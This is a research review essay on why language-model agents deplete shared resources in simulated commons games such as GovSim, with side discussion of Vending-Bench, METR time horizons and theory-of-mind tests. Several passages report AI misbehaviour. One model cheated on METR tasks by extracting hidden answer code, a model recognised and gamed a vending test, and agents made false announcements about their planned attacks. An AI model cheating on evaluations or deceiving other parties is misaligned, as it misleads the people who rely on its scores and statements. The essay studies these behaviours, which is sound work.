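A forecast should help agents that neglect later rounds because they cannot see what will happen in them. Bertolotti, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-enhanced Agent-Based Model of a Sustainability Game*, varied how far ahead such a forecast reached. They put 5 to 30 GPT-4o-mini agents into a game in which each player runs factories, builds weapons and can attack its neighbours. The players share an environment that starts with 2,000 units. Weapons and polluting factories use it up, players with clean factories can restore it, and everyone loses if it runs out.

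Before each decision, the program extended the environment's recent trend in a straight line and showed the agent the result. The forecast covered between 1 and 10 turns of a game that could last 100. For each simulation, the researchers randomly drew the forecast's length, the number of players and the number of neighbours each player had.

When agents received no instructions about strategy, several survived to the end in 38.78% of simulations, and all of them died in the rest. The average forecast covered 7.16 turns in simulations with survivors and 3.43 turns in those without, a large difference of about twice the standard deviation within either group. These averages are labeled in a caption in the paper as the length of the simulation, but simulations with several survivors ran for the full 100 turns, so the averages must refer to the forecast.

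The agents could benefit from the forecast without calculating anything themselves. GPT-4o-mini seems to have given later turns some weight once it could see them, which is evidence against the explanation that it simply ignores the future. However, a longer forecast also shows a larger, more alarming loss. If the environment is losing 50 units a turn, a one-turn forecast shows a loss of 50 and a ten-turn forecast shows a loss of 500. The agents may have reacted to the larger number without considering more turns.

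Instructions about strategy could matter more than the forecast. When every agent had to follow an environmentally friendly strategy, several survived in all 50 simulations, even with the shortest forecast. When the researchers assigned seven different strategies, some of which told agents to disregard the environment, groups rarely survived together. An agent that foresees damage may still not prevent it if its instructions are to disregard the environment.

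### Telling agents to value the future

A more direct approach is to change how much the agents care about later consequences. *Navigating Social Dilemmas with LLM-based Agents via Consideration of Future Consequences* (2025), by Nguyen, Le and colleagues, does this with a 12-statement questionnaire from social psychology that measures how much people consider the future consequences of their actions. Five of the statements describe someone who thinks about the long term, and seven describe someone who attends only to immediate concerns.

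The researchers used the statements in two ways. In the simpler one, they added either the long-term or the short-term statements to the prompt as a description of the agent's character. In the other, they recorded how the model's internal activity differed between the two sets of statements, then added that difference to its activity while it made decisions. By changing the strength of this adjustment, they could push the same model towards long-term or short-term behaviour without mentioning either in the prompt. They call an agent built in either way a CFC-Agent, after "consideration of future consequences".

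Nguyen and colleagues first tested agents in a small apple orchard with two regions, each holding up to five apples. Two agents could move between the regions, pick an apple or wait. In each region, the chance that a new apple would grow at each step equalled the share of apples still there, so an empty region could not recover. The game ended after 50 steps or when both regions were empty. They ran each type of agent 20 times with Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B.

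Agents told only to earn as much as possible soon stripped the orchard. Those with the short-term statements in their prompt were even greedier. Agents with the long-term statements held back when apples became scarce and waited or checked the other region, so the orchard lasted longer. In separate tests with groups of nine, the total harvest rose with the number of agents that had the long-term prompt.

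The statements do not mention apples or growth rates, so agents could not have learned from them how much was safe to harvest. Agents had therefore probably been giving later steps too little weight. But the statements also praise sacrifice in general, and an agent could follow them by picking less without planning further ahead.

As the researchers strengthened the internal adjustment in Llama, the orchard lasted longer, but beyond a certain strength the agents stopped picking apples even when it was safe. A patient agent that wanted the largest total harvest would have picked them. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that considering the future is not the same as being able to make good strategic decisions.

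An agent that values later rounds also needs to know how to act on that. All agents in the main tests received short instructions meant to help them use their memory and avoid invalid or badly coordinated moves. These instructions helped agents with the long-term prompt more than purely self-interested ones. For Qwen, they raised the total reward by 43.75 points with the long-term prompt and lowered it by 1 point for self-interested agents. For Llama, the gains were 30.75 and 8 points, respectively.

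Nguyen and colleagues also tested Llama-3-70B in five-agent fishing, pasture and pollution scenarios similar to GovSim's. In the original GovSim tests, all of the model's groups had collapsed in the first month. With an internal adjustment based on the questionnaire, its groups lasted 7 rounds in the fishery, 9 in the pasture and 10 in the pollution scenario. With one based on simpler statements about the future, they lasted 4, 2 and 2 rounds.

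The pasture result is the most informative because the long-term adjustment helped in a scenario where telling agents the threshold had failed. Llama-3-70B groups still collapsed in the first month when Piatti and colleagues gave them that threshold. This suggests that some of these agents knew or could have worked out the limit but gave it too little weight. The two results are not a controlled comparison, though, because the scenarios may differ from the original GovSim in other ways. The effect also depends heavily on how researchers describe concern for the future, as the large difference between the questionnaire and the simpler statements shows.

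### How a long history can crowd out the future

Agents may also give less thought to later rounds as their record of earlier ones grows. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models in four games in which players can cooperate or exploit one another. Two or three copies of the same model played for up to 500 rounds. The researchers told them to aim for the highest long-term total and said that each round would be followed by another with a high probability, such as 99%. At 99%, an agent can expect about 100 rounds, so it has good reason to consider the future.

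The researchers varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, the agents cooperated less when they saw a longer history. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it saw two past rounds and 20.6% when it saw 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or higher across the longer histories.

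Liu and colleagues measured how often the agents' written reasoning used terms about the long term, compared with terms about following past behaviour and avoiding risk. With 80 visible rounds, the forward-looking share was 0.504 in the combinations that kept cooperating and 0.340 in those that did not. Words about trust and cooperation became rarer, but words about betrayal and risk did not become much more frequent.

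Such counts cannot show that looking ahead caused the cooperation, because an agent that has already decided to cooperate will naturally write about its long-term benefits. To test whether it did, the researchers trained Mistral-7B on forward-looking reasoning from one of the games. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation then rose by 14.7 to 79.3 percentage points across the four games, three of which were not in the training material. But 98% of the selected reasoning examples had ended in a cooperative choice, so the model may mainly have learned to cooperate rather than to look further ahead.

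In one game, researchers replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented records of cooperation, and cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. The length of the text was therefore not the main problem. Agents seem to follow the pattern in the record, so a few early betrayals can keep influencing them for many rounds.

This effect can explain little of what happens in GovSim. Many of its groups collapse in the first month, before there is any history, and none ever has more than 11 months of it. The agents with the energy reserve saw no history. A long record of over-harvesting could matter more in a commons that runs for hundreds of rounds. The damage would also be harder to repair there than in Liu and colleagues' games, where players can return to full cooperation at any time because no resource has run out.

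Asking agents to reason before they chose often made the decline worse. In a two-player trust game, Llama-3.3-70B was shown 80 past rounds. It cooperated in every round when it answered without written reasoning, but only 6.9% of the time when it had to write out its reasoning first. Liu and colleagues found that the model often listed earlier betrayals in its reasoning, which may have made it easier to justify another one.

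## What other long-horizon tests show

Language models often do badly at long tasks even when each step is easy. Short-sighted harvesting could be an example of this weakness. If it is, models that handle other long tasks well should also be good at sustaining a shared resource.

"Planning" can refer to three abilities here. The first is execution, or carrying out many steps without a mistake, such as updating the stock correctly each month. The second is searching ahead for a good plan, such as working out that one sharp cut in harvests refills a depleted lake sooner than a slight one. The third is weighing later losses against present gains, as an agent does when it discounts later income.

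### How errors add up over many steps

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and a single mistake spoils the result. If mistakes are independent, the chance of completing t steps without one is pᵗ. The number of steps that a model can complete with probability s is therefore

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a flawless run falls to one half after 69 steps. At 99.9%, it takes 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this calculation to argue that a gain in accuracy too small to stand out on a short test can let a model complete much longer tasks.

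They then tested execution on its own by removing any need to plan. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, they gave it one word, and it had to look up the number and add it to a running total. All but the two smallest models almost always got the first turn right. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. An average accuracy of about 95% per turn would produce that result.

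The models also became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. The more wrong answers there were in a model's history, the more mistakes it made at turn 100. Larger models were no less prone to this. Qwen3's reasoning models were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

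In Liu and colleagues' games, a long record of play had a similar effect, but written reasoning often made it worse. Sinha and colleagues found that prompting an ordinary model to write out its reasoning did not remove the effect, and that the reasoning models did not refer back to their earlier answers. In a game against other players, an agent has good reason to look back, because the record shows how the others behave. This may help explain why the two findings differ.

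The researchers also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not add more than six. Among reasoning models, GPT-5 could add 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

Predicting the lake's stock at the start of month six takes only five subtractions and five doublings. An agent that answers without writing out the steps could lose track, but the leading reasoning models of 2025 should have been able to do the calculation easily if they attempted it.

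### Why compounding errors explain little in a commons

An agent in GovSim makes at most 12 harvest decisions, and the agents that drained the shared energy reserve had 24 rounds. At 99% accuracy per decision, an agent would make no mistakes in 89% of 12-decision runs and 79% of 24-decision runs. The odds are worse for a group because any member can damage the resource. Five agents make 60 harvest decisions in a year, and at the same accuracy, the chance that all 60 are right is 55%.

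But the formula assumes that one mistake ruins the run, which is rarely true in the fishery. If the other four agents take 10 tons each from a full lake, the fifth has to take more than 55 tons to make it collapse that month. After a smaller mistake, the group can still cut back. If it doesn't, the doubling magnifies the mistake even if the agents make no new ones.

The timing of the collapses is stronger evidence. Several models in the original GovSim tests lost the resource in the first month every time, so these models were choosing unsustainable harvests from the start. If occasional errors were the cause, most groups would survive the first month and fail later, because at 99% accuracy the chance that any of five agents makes a mistake in the first month is about 5%.

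Compounding errors could still explain some failures among stronger groups. GPT-4o's agents reached the twelfth month in one of five pasture runs. If any single bad choice could end a run, an error rate of just under 3% per choice would produce that result. The month-by-month harvests would show whether those groups collapsed after a single mistake or overgrazed steadily.

### How much searching a commons requires

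Sinha and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models could not match conventional planning programs, but argue that researchers have mistaken some execution failures for planning failures. In a puzzle study by Shojaee and colleagues, models failed when the puzzles were long enough, but only after following the correct plan for many steps. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the models knew the plan and made mistakes carrying it out, although the failures had seemed to show that they could not really reason.

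GovSim requires very little search. The group's best plan is to keep fishing at the threshold, cutting its catch first if the stock is low. Even an agent that looks only two months ahead has reason to wait if it trusts the others.

An agent that helps to empty a full lake in the first month has therefore not failed at planning many months ahead. It may not have looked even one month ahead, may have distrusted the others, or may have cared little about later income. Agents in Gupta and colleagues' fishery have a harder task because they have to discover the growth rate themselves.

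### Running a vending machine for a simulated year

Running a small business resembles managing a commons more than adding numbers does, because the stock an agent orders today affects its income for weeks. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine. The agent has to find suppliers, order goods by email, wait several days for delivery, restock the machine, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee. It sees only the most recent part of its history but can keep notes. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, and the score is the value of the agent's cash and unsold goods at the end.

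Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs and o3-mini averaged $907, while one person who played for five hours finished with $844. Results varied widely between runs, and in one run Sonnet sold nothing. On average, every model stopped making sales before its run ended.

Sonnet's shortest run went wrong because the agent wrongly thought its orders had arrived, so it could not restock the machine. It also misread the rule for bankruptcy, declared the business closed, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee kept coming out of its account. Even in Sonnet's most profitable run, the agent ordered new goods when it could have refilled the machine from storage. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between failures and when the model's visible history filled up, so they doubt that limited memory was the cause.

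Most of these are failures of execution, in which the agent loses track of what it has and what is on the way. They are weak evidence about patience because the agent, unlike a fisherman, cannot give up later income for a quick gain. It gets no extra score for earning money early, and its sales do not reduce later demand, which the simulation calculates each day from prices, weather, season and product variety.

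The test's successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, runs for a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may cheat, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders than in the original test, and is scored only on its bank balance at the end of the year.

Andon Labs, which runs both tests, also lets agents compete by operating vending machines at the same location. Its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) gives results for three models, both working alone and competing. The table adds two high scores from the leaderboard for agents working alone. All figures are average final balances.

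| Model | Alone | With rivals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | – |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

The best models now work steadily all year, avoiding the stagnation that ruined many earlier runs, and get better prices from suppliers. They could still improve a lot. Astra made about a quarter of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. That estimate is a calculation, and no one has achieved it.

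Newer models do not always score higher. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th. The model recognised the test and recalled details of the test's design from the published paper. When a supplier went bankrupt or a customer complained, it treated the event as a possible trap. It placed only small orders, so it did not get wholesale prices.

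The agent may have placed small orders out of short-sightedness, since they save cash today but cost more later. It may also have been too cautious, as GPT-4o was when it left in the lake many of the fish it could safely have caught. The final balance doesn't show which explanation is right. *AutoVend (2026)*, which introduces a newer vending-business benchmark, likewise warns that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

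When the models had rivals, Opus 5.5 earned 12% less and the other two earned about a quarter less. Competition can lower prices and divide customers, but it does not use up a stock that has to regrow.

### The growing length of software tasks

The evidence for rapid progress on long tasks comes largely from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks and fits a curve relating those times to a model's chance of success. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, and the model may finish them much faster.

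In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Since 2024, the horizon had doubled about every 89 days. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours and included a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's frequent cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

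Equal proportional increases in task length do not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the time horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models. For the models, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than two-minute tasks. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

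In a further METR update released in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also conclude that capabilities are becoming harder to measure. The update includes longer and more open-ended tasks. METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

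Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. METR cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and that horizons vary greatly between fields.

Unlike a commons, METR's software tasks have no rivals and no regrowing stock, and they do not require the agent to give up income now to succeed later. A GovSim run may not be a long task by METR's standard, because a person who knew the rules could probably choose 12 harvests in well under an hour. A model can therefore improve from one-hour to 16-hour software tasks without becoming more willing to leave fish in the lake.

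### Comparing planning scores with survival in a commons

No published study seems to have compared the same models' scores on a long planning test and a commons test. Piatti and colleagues' four tests come closest, but each of their questions covers a single month. The only other evidence comes from models that happen to appear in separate studies, and several of these models' scores do not fit the idea of one general planning ability.

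GPT-4o kept the GovSim fishery alive in every run, while GPT-4o-mini's groups emptied it in the first month. In the original Vending-Bench, however, GPT-4o-mini averaged $582 and GPT-4o averaged $335. Claude Sonnet 4 could add more numbers in one reply than DeepSeek-R1, but R1's groups lasted significantly longer in Gupta and colleagues' rich environment. DeepSeek-V3 could add only a few numbers without written reasoning, yet it played GovSim's fishery almost perfectly.

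A few mismatches between studies with different prompts and few runs cannot rule out a general link between planning scores and survival in a commons. Newer models tend to score higher on planning tests and survive longer, but greater general ability could explain both, as with GovSim's four tests.

Researchers could make a more direct comparison by giving each model a GovSim lake to itself. If a model emptied its own lake, distrust of others could not be the reason, and researchers could check whether its planning scores predicted the failure. If it preserved its own lake but helped ruin a shared one, they would have to examine what it expected the other agents to do.

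## Misjudging what the other agents will take

The five agents sharing a lake choose their catches at the same time, so to work out a safe catch, each needs to know the stock and forecast what the other four will take. An agent that knows exactly how the fish breed and cares about every future month can still help empty the lake if its forecast is wrong.

### The safe harvest depends on a forecast

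Let h be the stock and S the total that the other four agents take. The most the fifth can take without shrinking the stock is

h/2 − S

or nothing, if S is more than half the stock. In a full lake of 100 tons, that is 50 tons minus whatever the others take.

An agent that expects 10 tons from each neighbour therefore takes 10 itself. If each neighbour actually takes 12, the total is 58 tons and the next month's stock is 84. If all five repeat their catches, the stock falls to 52, and the third month's catch empties the lake. With an accurate forecast, the agent would have taken only 2 tons and the lake would have stayed full. If the neighbours take 13 tons each, or 52 in all, the stock falls even if the fifth agent takes nothing.

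An error of one ton per neighbour changes the apparent safe harvest by four tons. This is especially risky when the agents are copies of one model and all make the same error. Suppose each agent wants the largest catch that won't shrink the stock. If each expects the others to take 10 tons each, it also takes 10, and the forecast is correct. If each expects the others to take 8, it concludes that 18 is safe, so together they take 90 tons and start the next month with 20. If each expects the others to take 12, it takes only 2, and the group leaves 40 tons in the lake that it could have caught safely.

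### How expecting greed helps to cause collapse

An agent that overestimates how much the others will take catches too little if it aims to protect the stock. If it wants the most income for itself, it can instead catch too much, because catching less now raises its later income only if the others leave enough fish behind.

Suppose the neighbours' catches stay the same every month, and s is the fifth agent's safe harvest from a full lake. It can take s every month or empty the lake now for 50 + s. With no set end to the fishing, steady fishing is worth at least as much if the discount factor is at least

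50/(50 + s)

The table shows how quickly this rises as the agent expects more from its neighbours.

| Expected catch per neighbour | Safe harvest | Catch from emptying the lake | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tons | 18 tons | 68 tons | 0.74 |
| 10 tons | 10 tons | 60 tons | 0.83 |
| 11 tons | 6 tons | 56 tons | 0.89 |
| 12 tons | 2 tons | 52 tons | 0.96 |
| 13 tons | 0 tons | 48 tons | no value is enough |

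If each neighbour takes 13 tons a month, even a perfectly patient agent does best by emptying the lake at once. If it takes nothing this month, the stock falls to 96 tons, and the neighbours leave it only 44 the next month. An agent that expects each neighbour to take three tons too many can therefore behave exactly like one that doesn't care about the future.

If an agent's forecast is more pessimistic, such as 25 tons per neighbour, it expects the lake to be empty by the end of the month and so has no later harvests to weigh against the current one. GovSim allocates scarce fish at random, so an agent that asks for 10 tons will probably get them, while one that asks for 25 or more can expect about 20.

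If all five agents reason this way, they empty the lake, and each is proved right that the others would be greedy. Yet each would have had reason to fish steadily if it had expected the others to do so. We therefore can't tell from the final catches whether the agents were greedy from the start or only expected the others to be.

The calculation also treats the neighbours' catches as fixed. If they would cut back after seeing one agent's restraint or hearing an objection, emptying the lake is a mistake even when the agent correctly predicts this month's catches. The agent also needs to predict how the others will later respond to what it does.

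### What happened without discussion

Discussion could help with both predictions. Piatti and colleagues tested its value by removing it for the four models that had survived in more than 10% of their runs. They report a statistically significant 22% rise in over-usage. The 22% appears to mean percentage points, since the 12 published comparisons show an average rise of about 21 points.

Survival time fell by about one month on average, a drop that was not statistically significant. The table gives the mean survival time in months, first with discussion and then without it. One row is labeled GPT-4-turbo here instead of GPT-4, as in the original, because its scores with discussion are GPT-4-turbo's.

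| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 → 12.0 | 6.6 → 4.0 | 9.2 → 2.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 → 12.0 | 2.0 → 2.8 | 5.8 → 2.8 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 9.6 → 10.5 | 10.2 → 2.3 | 1.0 → 3.8 |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 → 10.2 | 3.2 → 4.4 | 3.6 → 3.0 |

Without discussion, groups lasted longer in five of the 12 comparisons, shorter in five, and equally long in two. Qwen-110B's fishery groups lasted 10.2 months without discussion and 6.6 with it, but that difference could be chance, since there were five runs and their results varied widely. The largest losses from removing discussion, in Opus's pasture and GPT-4o's river, are more convincing.

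The over-usage scores probably exaggerate what discussion achieved. The scores for runs with discussion seem to include something besides harvests, judging by Claude-3 Haiku's 35.71%. Scores for runs without discussion fit a count of harvests alone. For example, GPT-4o's 31.67% in the fishery matches 95 of the 300 harvests in its five 12-month runs.

If the additional entries are turns of conversation, talking lowers the over-usage score even when nobody catches less. A group that overfished with every catch could score 36% with discussion and 100% without it. GPT-4-turbo's apparent rise in the pasture, from 35% with discussion to 74% without it, might therefore be a fall in actual overuse. But the additional entries could not explain GPT-4o's result in the fishery, where over-usage rose from 0.35% to 31.67%.

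### Better forecasts or agreements

Discussion might help because agents reveal what they already intend to catch, which improves the others' forecasts. It might also change their intentions by producing an agreement. If all five agents agree to catch 10 tons each and expect one another to comply, they can use that figure as their forecast, though nothing in GovSim enforces the agreement.

Piatti and colleagues found that in most conversations the agents settled on limits at or below the sustainability threshold. They used GPT-4-turbo to classify the messages, and one researcher agreed with its detailed labels in 72% of a sample of 100. Negotiation made up 62% of messages according to the paper's introduction and its breakdown by model, although another passage gives 54%. Nearly all the other messages shared information.

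This favours agreements, but not decisively. GPT-4o negotiated the most, in about 80% of its messages, and its groups lasted several months less in two versions when they could no longer talk. But GPT-4-turbo negotiated in 74% of its pasture messages, and its groups there lasted only two months even with discussion. Discussion can also give an agent the 10-ton figure it had failed to calculate, which would help without improving its forecast or securing a promise.

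Removing the discussion may also have removed the agents' best evidence for forecasting each other's catches, because the mayor normally announces each agent's catch at the start of it. Researchers could separate the two effects by keeping the announcement in every run and asking each agent privately, before and after the discussion, how much it plans to catch and how much it expects each neighbour to catch. If only the forecasts changed, the discussion would be improving the agents' information about each other, but if the planned catches changed too, the agents would be influencing one another.

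### A newcomer who ignores the limit

Even a forecast based on months of experience can fail when the group changes. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents share the resource for three months, then added a fifth that had not seen the earlier rounds. They instructed it to act as someone who wanted to make money, was willing to break rules and did not care whether any fish remained. The survival rate was 33.3%, compared with 53.3% in ordinary runs, and mean survival time was 6.6 months instead of 9.3.

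All five fishery groups lasted the full year. In one published example, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month, then took less after the others objected. No pasture or pollution group survived. Every pasture run ended in the fourth or fifth month, which was the newcomer's first or second.

The published figures for the river suggest that the newcomer did not cause every collapse. Agents there gained 12 units on average, with a standard deviation of 10.95. Three runs with gains of 20 and two with gains of zero would produce those figures. The gains therefore seem to cover only the months after the newcomer arrived, and two of the five rivers had probably collapsed before then. The survival times are consistent with this, since runs of 2, 3, 4, 4 and 4 months would give the published average and spread.

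In the other three river runs, the newcomer seems to have done the damage at once. Equality averaged 43%. If the four original owners produced equal amounts, the newcomer used about 77 of the 100 units and each of them used about 6. The original owners could not have prevented a decline even by producing nothing. Three months of one another's restraint had also given them no reason to expect a decline.

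The test has other weaknesses as a measure of one agent's greed. The number of runs that survived fell by only three, from eight to five out of 15. The researchers also changed the original agents' instructions to say that they cared about their village and its people, so the newcomer was not the only difference from the ordinary runs. For the fishery, the published comparison mistakenly uses GPT-4-turbo's ordinary results instead of GPT-4o's. It shows the gain per agent falling from 109 tons to 81, but GPT-4o's ordinary gain was only 71.

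### Groups that mix two models

An agent can upset other agents' forecasts without being instructed to be greedy. Curvo and colleagues put GPT-4o-mini into fishery groups with DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4-turbo. Groups made up only of GPT-4o-mini empty the lake in the first month, while groups made up only of DeepSeek-V3 or only of GPT-4-turbo keep it full.

| Group | Mean survival time (months) | Survival rate |
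|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | 100% |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 | one of three runs |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 0% |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 1.3 | 0% |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3.7 | 0% |

GPT-4o-mini took too much in the first month but cut its catch after talking to the stronger models. In a published conversation, a DeepSeek agent called John points out that Luke, a GPT-4o-mini agent, has caught more than the others, and suggests a limit of 10 tons each. Luke replies that it took 20 tons because "it might help me get ahead", and offers to take 10 if everyone else does.

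That explanation does not fit an agent that expected the others to be greedy, because Luke could get ahead with 20 tons only if they took less. But Luke gave it afterwards, under criticism, so it is weak evidence of what the model expected when it chose how much to take. The offer still depends on a forecast, because Luke promises to hold back only if the others do too.

Agents sometimes began cooperating too late to save the group. With three DeepSeek agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents, both models reduced the danger by cooperating after the first harvest, but two of the three runs still ended, one after 3 months and the other after 4. Groups with a GPT-4o-mini majority rarely reached a second month. There were too few runs to determine the exact mix at which a group can no longer recover.

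The limit itself may have contributed to the problem. If four agents take 10 tons each from a full lake and one takes 20, they leave 40 tons, which grow to 80. If all five then keep a promise to take 10 tons each month, the stock falls to 60 and then 20, and the fourth month's harvest empties the lake. A 10-ton limit would have been safe in the first month but is too high in the second, when the sustainable equal share is only 8 tons.

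This may be what happened to the groups with four GPT-4-turbo agents. They lasted 3.7 months on average, and 69% of their harvests exceeded the equal share, even though groups made up only of GPT-4-turbo agents never exceeded it in the same study. The monthly catches would show whether they kept to 10 tons. DeepSeek's agents did better with a single GPT-4o-mini neighbour. They sometimes took less than the usual share to make up for its first catch, so they must have gone below the limit John proposed.

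### When messages mislead

An agent can forecast other agents' harvests from their messages only if the senders do what they announce. In GovSim, the mayor reports the true catches, so an agent cannot hide past overfishing, but it can still promise to take 10 tons and then take 30.

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents' announcements matched their later actions in the factories-and-weapons game that Bertolotti and colleagues had used to test longer forecasts. The game was played by 20 GPT-5-mini agents, each with about five neighbours. In some conditions, each agent could announce whether it would attack next turn, and whom. The comparison covered about 18,700 announcements.

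Agents made false announcements 44% of the time when the prompt did not give them permission to lie, and 65% of the time when it did. Most false announcements named a target that the agent then spared, or named one neighbour when the agent attacked another. In only 0.4% to 2% of all announcements did an agent promise peace and then attack. That range does not measure how reliable promises of peace were, because it also depends on how often agents made them.

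Bhandary and colleagues count every mismatch as a lie, but an agent may have announced its plan honestly and changed it when the situation changed. The 44% is a better measure of reliability than of intent, since a neighbour that believed every announcement would have been wrong nearly half the time, whatever the sender meant.

Even so, the shared environment did better when agents could make announcements. It ran out in 7% of runs instead of 40%, and the amount left at the end rose from 26% to 42% of the starting level. Better forecasts could explain this, but so could the fall in the share of agents that survived, from 65% to 35%, because fewer survivors would use up less of the environment.

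Giving agents a record of their neighbours' truthfulness preserved more of the environment but hardly changed how often they made false announcements. The record may have helped agents decide whom to believe.

These results apply only loosely to fishing. The announcements concerned attacks, and the shared environment could not regrow, although the researchers told the agents they could restore it. The findings on showing agents the remaining stock are also inconsistent. The paper's abstract links seeing the stock to less depletion, but in the detailed results, agents that started with 10,000 units preserved 57% of them when they could see the total and 73% when they could not.

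GovSim has an option that would allow a closer test, in which the mayor does not announce the catches and agents can lie about what they took as well as what they plan to take. Borah also includes a commons game with misrepresentation, in which three peasants share the pool with a more powerful king.

### No direct test of harvest forecasts found

A search found no commons study that scores language models' forecasts of their neighbours' harvests against the actual catches. GovSim's unguided threshold test does not do this, although its description suggests it does. Without such scores, researchers can only infer from the agents' catches and conversations that a group collapsed because its members misjudged one another.

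The closest experiment is in *Theory of Scene*, which runs GovSim without discussion. In one condition, each agent compares its earlier predictions with what the others did, revises its view of them, predicts their next actions and chooses its best response. In the paper's own method, each agent decides from the shared situation whether the group must divide the resource, then takes its share, without having to predict what the others will do.

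The total gain was 207 with prediction and 400 with the paper's method. These must be totals for the whole group, since GovSim's maximum for one agent is 120. The researchers attribute the lower gain to the agents' similarity, because copies of one model make matching forecasts and then adjust their choices identically. The five fishermen who each expect 8 tons and take 18 make this kind of mistake. But a low gain alone doesn't show whether the forecasts were wrong or the agents responded badly to accurate ones.

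In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) asks models directly what they expect other players to contribute, though the game has no regrowing resource. Four players receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so a contributor loses 0.6 on each token while the group gains. People typically contribute about half at first and less in later rounds. Contributions from Qwen2.5 models stayed level or rose at every model size, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

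Teo concludes that the models do not revise their beliefs about the others during a game. Steady contributions do not establish this, because when all the players are copies of one model and contribute steadily, even an agent that updates its forecast perfectly would have no reason to change it. A stronger test would place the model among players whose contributions fall and check whether its stated forecasts also fall.

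## Predicting another agent and acting on the prediction

An agent has to forecast its neighbours' harvests and then choose a harvest that suits the forecast, and it can fail at either task. Suppose an agent's forecast implies that 10 tons are safe, but it takes 15, and its neighbours then take so much that only 2 tons would have been safe. The agent has taken 13 tons too many. Of these, 8 come from the wrong forecast, and the other 5 would have been too many even if the forecast had been right.

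Separating an agent's errors in predicting others from its errors in acting on those predictions requires its forecast as well as the harvests. Researchers have made similar comparisons in simpler two-player games but reached different conclusions about which ability is weaker.

### The dispute over false-belief tests

Psychologists have long tested theory of mind with stories in which a character believes something the reader knows to be false. In one story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and cannot look inside, but she reads the label. A reader who can separate Sam's belief from the truth will say that she expects to find chocolate.

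In 2023, Michal Kosinski and, separately, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did very well on such tests. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have spontaneously emerged in the models. Tomer Ullman then showed that small changes to the stories could make GPT-3.5 fail. In one variant the bag was transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn, and in another she could not read the label. The model still tended to answer that she expected chocolate. *ToMBench* (2024) compares this kind of success to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from its questioner.

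GPT-4 handled variants that GPT-3.5 had failed, so Ullman's examples are weak evidence about current models. Later tests are harder. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one on which GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored only slightly above chance. In another, models play characters and write down each character's thoughts before speaking, and even strong models do worse than people, especially on false beliefs. But GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B date from 2024, and the more detailed evidence on 2026 models comes from games.

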